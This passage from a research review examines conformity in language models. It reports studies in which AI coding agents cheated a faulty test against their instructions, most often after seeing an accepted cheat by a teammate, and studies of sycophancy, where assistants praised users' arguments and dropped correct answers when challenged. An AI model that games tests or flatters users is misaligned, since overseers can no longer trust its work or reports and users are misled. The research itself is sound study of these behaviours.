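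People show the same pattern more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which 58% conformed to their own group and 8% to another. Asch's students made far fewer errors with one truthful ally, but for the models, a correct ally from the majority's group made no real difference, and a correct ally from outside the model's own group increased its conformity to an in-group majority to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic conformity rate and removed most of the group effects.

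### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether a model keeps to a rule, which is closer to an enacted value. AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly.

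Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Part of that gap may exist because some problems tempted every member of a team. When Vaid planted the cheats instead, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments.

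The agents behind the 44% figure had seen no cheating, but their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked without teammates. Much of the effect may therefore come from learning what the system rewards.

Vaid considers two explanations for the rest. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agent how to pass the test. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer judged the cheats and rejected all but one, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Agents also copied cheats that didn't come from a teammate, though less often. They did so in 72 of 84 cases when Vaid presented the cheat as their own earlier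 attempt, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate.

A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early. It reduced cheating to about 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% still cheated if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's behavior in one setting may not carry over to another.

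### Agreeing with the user

Earlier research mostly studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants praised arguments more when users said they liked them, and often dropped correct answers when challenged. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

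Sharma and colleagues suspected that the human ratings used in preference learning encourage models to agree with users. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

Later work suggested that the ratings were less important. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that set, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Agreement was also often appropriate, for example because the user was right.

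Some cases are more worrying than the averages. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers classed as invalid, raters in one set favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So raters don't all reward flattery, and how researchers recruit and instruct them may matter a good deal.

Even a weak preference could have a large effect if training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when agreeable answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and found that it was largely in place before preference learning began, and that preference learning often changed it little. The two results are compatible, because the proof gives the condition under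 which amplification occurs but doesn't show how often developers meet it.

### Did models inherit conformity from people?

The simplest rival explanation is that models use the prompt sensibly. Suppose a model is 90% sure of answer A and spreads the other 10% evenly over B, C and D. Three participants then choose B. If they are honest and independent, and each is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to pick any wrong option, the probability of B becomes:

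$$\frac{0.033 \times 0.7^3}{0.033 \times 0.7^3 + 0.9 \times 0.1^3 + 2 \times 0.033 \times 0.1^3} \approx 0.92$$

The model should switch, even though the researcher will record the switch as an error. This explanation also fits the results for words that were far in meaning, since an answer to which the model assigns almost no probability needs much more support.

It fits less well with Hu and Qu's *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026). They gave six small open models a question, inserted a wrong answer six times and asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

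| What the models saw before answering again | Abandoned a correct answer |
|---|---|
| A request to check the answer | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity occurred even without a group. Answers from six named speakers had less effect than six unattributed lines, even though they should be better evidence. In a separate test, models still conformed 52% of the time when the prompt described the lines as an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu think the models treat repeated text as evidence, but if so, the models don't weigh it very sensibly. An unattributed line may also look like a hint from the user, so removing the named speakers may not remove all social influence. Larger models may behave differently, but any experiment that doesn't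 test unattributed lines could mistake the effect of repetition for social influence.

Another explanation is that training rewards models for agreeing with users, and they come to agree with other participants too. Conformity should then be stronger in models that have had this training than in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Zhu and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained further as assistants, and found that the assistant version conformed less in every pair. However, the base models may just have been continuing a pattern after reading the same answer nine times.

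The evidence on whether models conform to users is more mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, while a check on OpenAI's base models did not. It attributes part of the disagreement to measurement, because counting changed answers does not separate how strongly a user's claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its first answer. Later training mostly changes how firmly the model holds that answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) may help explain the conflict. It describes how following an answer suggested in the prompt appeared very early in pretraining, while giving up a correct answer after a bare challenge was largely absent from base models and present after later training. These two behaviors probably have different causes.

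The remaining possibility, imitation of human text, would naturally explain why public votes and arbitrary group labels matter, since people write a great deal about reputation and loyalty. But it doesn't predict that a correct ally would sometimes make conformity worse. Models have also very likely been trained on descriptions of Asch's experiments, and could reproduce the result without having learned the habit from ordinary conversation. A better test would compare otherwise identical models trained on text with and without examples of people giving way to a group. Without such a test, conformity in models is weak evidence that they inherited it from humans, although imitation probably explains some of it.

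### Few of the tests concern values

Most of these experiments used facts, synonyms, fruit or code. Zhu and colleagues included political opinions, but a model's answer to a political question may not reflect any stable view. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to testing values by having three other agents argue for or against a model's first judgement of a moral dilemma. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), three models discussed dilemmas and then reflected privately, and the groups leaned further towards outcome-based judgements than single models did. Bostyn and Roets had found that people conformed only to majorities that leaned away from such judgements. But both model studies involve arguments, so a model may change its judgement because of the reasons it reads and not because it is outnumbered.

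It is also unclear what internalisation would mean for a model. Its parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so whatever a group has changed normally disappears when the next conversation begins. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A group could change a model's values lastingly only if its influence reached the data used to train a later model, and Vaid leaves open whether cheating can spread that way.
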